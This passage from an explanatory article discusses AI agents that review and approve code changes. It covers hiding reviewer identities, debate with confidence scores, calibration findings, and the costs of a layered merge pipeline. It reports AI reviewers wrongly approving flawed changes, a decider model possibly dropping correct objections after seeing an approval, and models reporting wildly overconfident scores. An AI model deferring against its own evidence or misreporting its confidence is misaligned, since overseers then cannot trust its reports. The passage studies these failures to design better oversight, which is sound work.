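Training was not always necessary either. Qwen3 4B reached the same 90% on MMLU-Pro without it, though on GPQA training raised the score from 57.5% to 70.0%. The missing answer key may explain why GPQA was harder. A model has to work out which past answers were right before it can identify the reliable peer, and the two small models picked that peer only 40% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A merge pipeline that records how past changes turned out could supply the outcomes, so the decider would not have to infer them.

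### Hiding who sent the report

The software can remove names, titles and model families from a report before the deciding agent reads it, so that unearned rank or a shared model family doesn't affect the decision. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared three defences for agents that coordinate others. Hiding identity cues helped most consistently, while checking before acting helped only when the check returned enough evidence.

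Hiding reviewers' identities may help little if the labels weren't causing problems. *More Debate, Same Evidence* reports that anonymity changed accuracy by at most one or two points on three datasets. Removing labels can also remove useful information. A decider that doesn't know two reviewers are copies of one model may count their agreement twice, and one that can't identify a reviewer can't look up its record. It makes more sense for the software to keep the identities, calculate each reviewer's track record and the overlap between reviewers, and give the decider only the results. Even then, the decider may recognise a writing style like its own.

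### Exchanging numerical confidence

When two reviewers disagree, it would help the decider to know how sure each one is. Lin and Hooi had GPT-4o mini debate either Llama 3.1 70B or Phi-4, all models from 2024. In each of three rounds, each agent gave its answer, reasons and a recalibrated confidence score. On one broad set of academic questions, the GPT and Llama pair got 78.3% right without scores and 83.1% with self-reported confidence scores.

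Part of that gain comes from how the software picked the final answer. When two agents disagreed, it chose between their answers at random if there were no confidence scores, and otherwise chose the more confident agent's answer. But the agents' own final answers improved too (Llama's from 76.7% to 83.1%), so the scores also affected the discussion. However, Llama, the better of the two agents, had reached 82.0% alone, so the debate improved its result by only about a point. On a set of long calculations, Phi-4 alone did better than any of its debates with GPT.

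Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained agents both to give honest scores and to use the scores of others. Five copies of a small model debated for five rounds and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Apart from a scaling factor, the reward for the score was

*log(confidence) if the answer is right, log(1 − confidence) if it is wrong*

An agent that is right 60% of the time would average −0.98 by claiming 90% and −0.67 by claiming 60%, so honesty pays.

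Debate between agents trained to give calibrated confidence beat a simple majority vote in 15 of 16 comparisons, but usually by only one or two points and at most by 6.2. Ordinary debate could lower accuracy. On school maths, Qwen2.5 7B got 90.8% right alone but 84.7% after debating. When debates started from more varied answers, agents trained to be calibrated won 15 of 16 comparisons against agents trained only to choose the best answer, so the confidence reward itself seems to help.

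Zhu and colleagues also prove that weighting answers by confidence moves a group towards the truth, on average, if more confident answers are more often right. Suppose three reviewers wrongly call a change safe with a confidence of 5 and two correctly call it unsafe with a confidence of 9. The weighted vote is 18 to 15 for "unsafe". If all five report 9, the vote is 27 to 18 for "safe", the same outcome as without weighting. If the wrong reviewers are more confident, weighting can overturn a correct majority.

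Untrained models often report useless confidence scores. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a Ministral model reported an average confidence of 98.1 on hard maths problems but got 14.4% right. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, every agent reported exactly the same number. Debate also narrowed the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. *More Debate, Same Evidence* found a correlation of only 0.10 between confidence and correctness after a second round. Answers given 60% to 70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time, compared with about 58% for those given 90% or more.

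Recalibration could lower Ministral's confidence from 98 to 14, which would match its accuracy but wouldn't show which 14% of its answers were right. In the other case, Platt scaling can't correct the numbers because its curve only rises or only falls, but histogram binning could lower the top group to 58%. Either way, a developer needs to test whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones before using it to make decisions.

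Debate may be unnecessary. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) reviews research showing that the gains from debate are unstable and often come from combining several answers rather than from exchanging arguments. Some of the methods it describes use confidence only to decide whether to start a debate.

### The merge pipeline, rebuilt

Suppose, as before, that the reviewer approves 755 of 1,000 changes, 90 of them wrongly, and that a check costs 5 and catches 90% of flaws without false alarms. Now suppose also that 400 of the changes are cosmetic, 400 are ordinary and 200 affect logins. A bad merge costs 10, 100 or 1,000 respectively, and the reviewer is equally accurate on all three kinds. The steps could then run in this order:

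| Step | Cost per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|
| 1. Software sorts the changes by how much damage a flaw could do | Almost nothing |
| 2. Software runs the tests and keeps its own log of what the agents did | Computing time for the tests; storage of 1.1 to 2.8 times the agents' logs |
| 3. The reviewer sends a verdict, a numerical confidence, the evidence it used and a list of what it didn't test | A slightly longer report |
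| 4. The decider reads all 600 ordinary and login changes and records its judgment before it sees any report | 3,000 |
| 5. Software releases the report without names or titles, and with the track record in place of the stated confidence | Almost nothing to run, but it needs known outcomes |
| 6. A different model checks the roughly 135 login changes that are still approved | About 675 |
| 7. Someone audits 30 of the 302 approved cosmetic changes at random after the merge | 150 |

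In step 4, the decider also has to read the 147 changes that the reviewer rejected, at a cost of 735. If the software asked only about approved changes, the decider could infer the verdict from the request. The extra reading may also let the decider rescue some of the 21 safe changes among those rejected. Cosmetic changes can skip this step, since checking one is worthwhile only if it is more than 56% likely to be bad. The audits in step 7 keep the track record for cosmetic changes accurate, though at 30 audits per 1,000 changes, collecting 200 outcomes would take nearly 7,000 changes.

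The rebuilt pipeline costs about 4,700 in total, with about 3,800 for the checks and 900 for the flaws that remain. Checking each approved change once would cost about 6,000, and merging them all unchecked would cost about 22,000.

These totals assume that the decider doesn't drop its correct objections after reading an approval. If it dropped half of them, the cost would rise by about 2,500, which is why its note has to stay in view during step 5. The totals also assume that the second model in step 6 misses different flaws from the decider. If it missed exactly the same ones, the total would be about 6,300, and the company would have done better to check every approval once.
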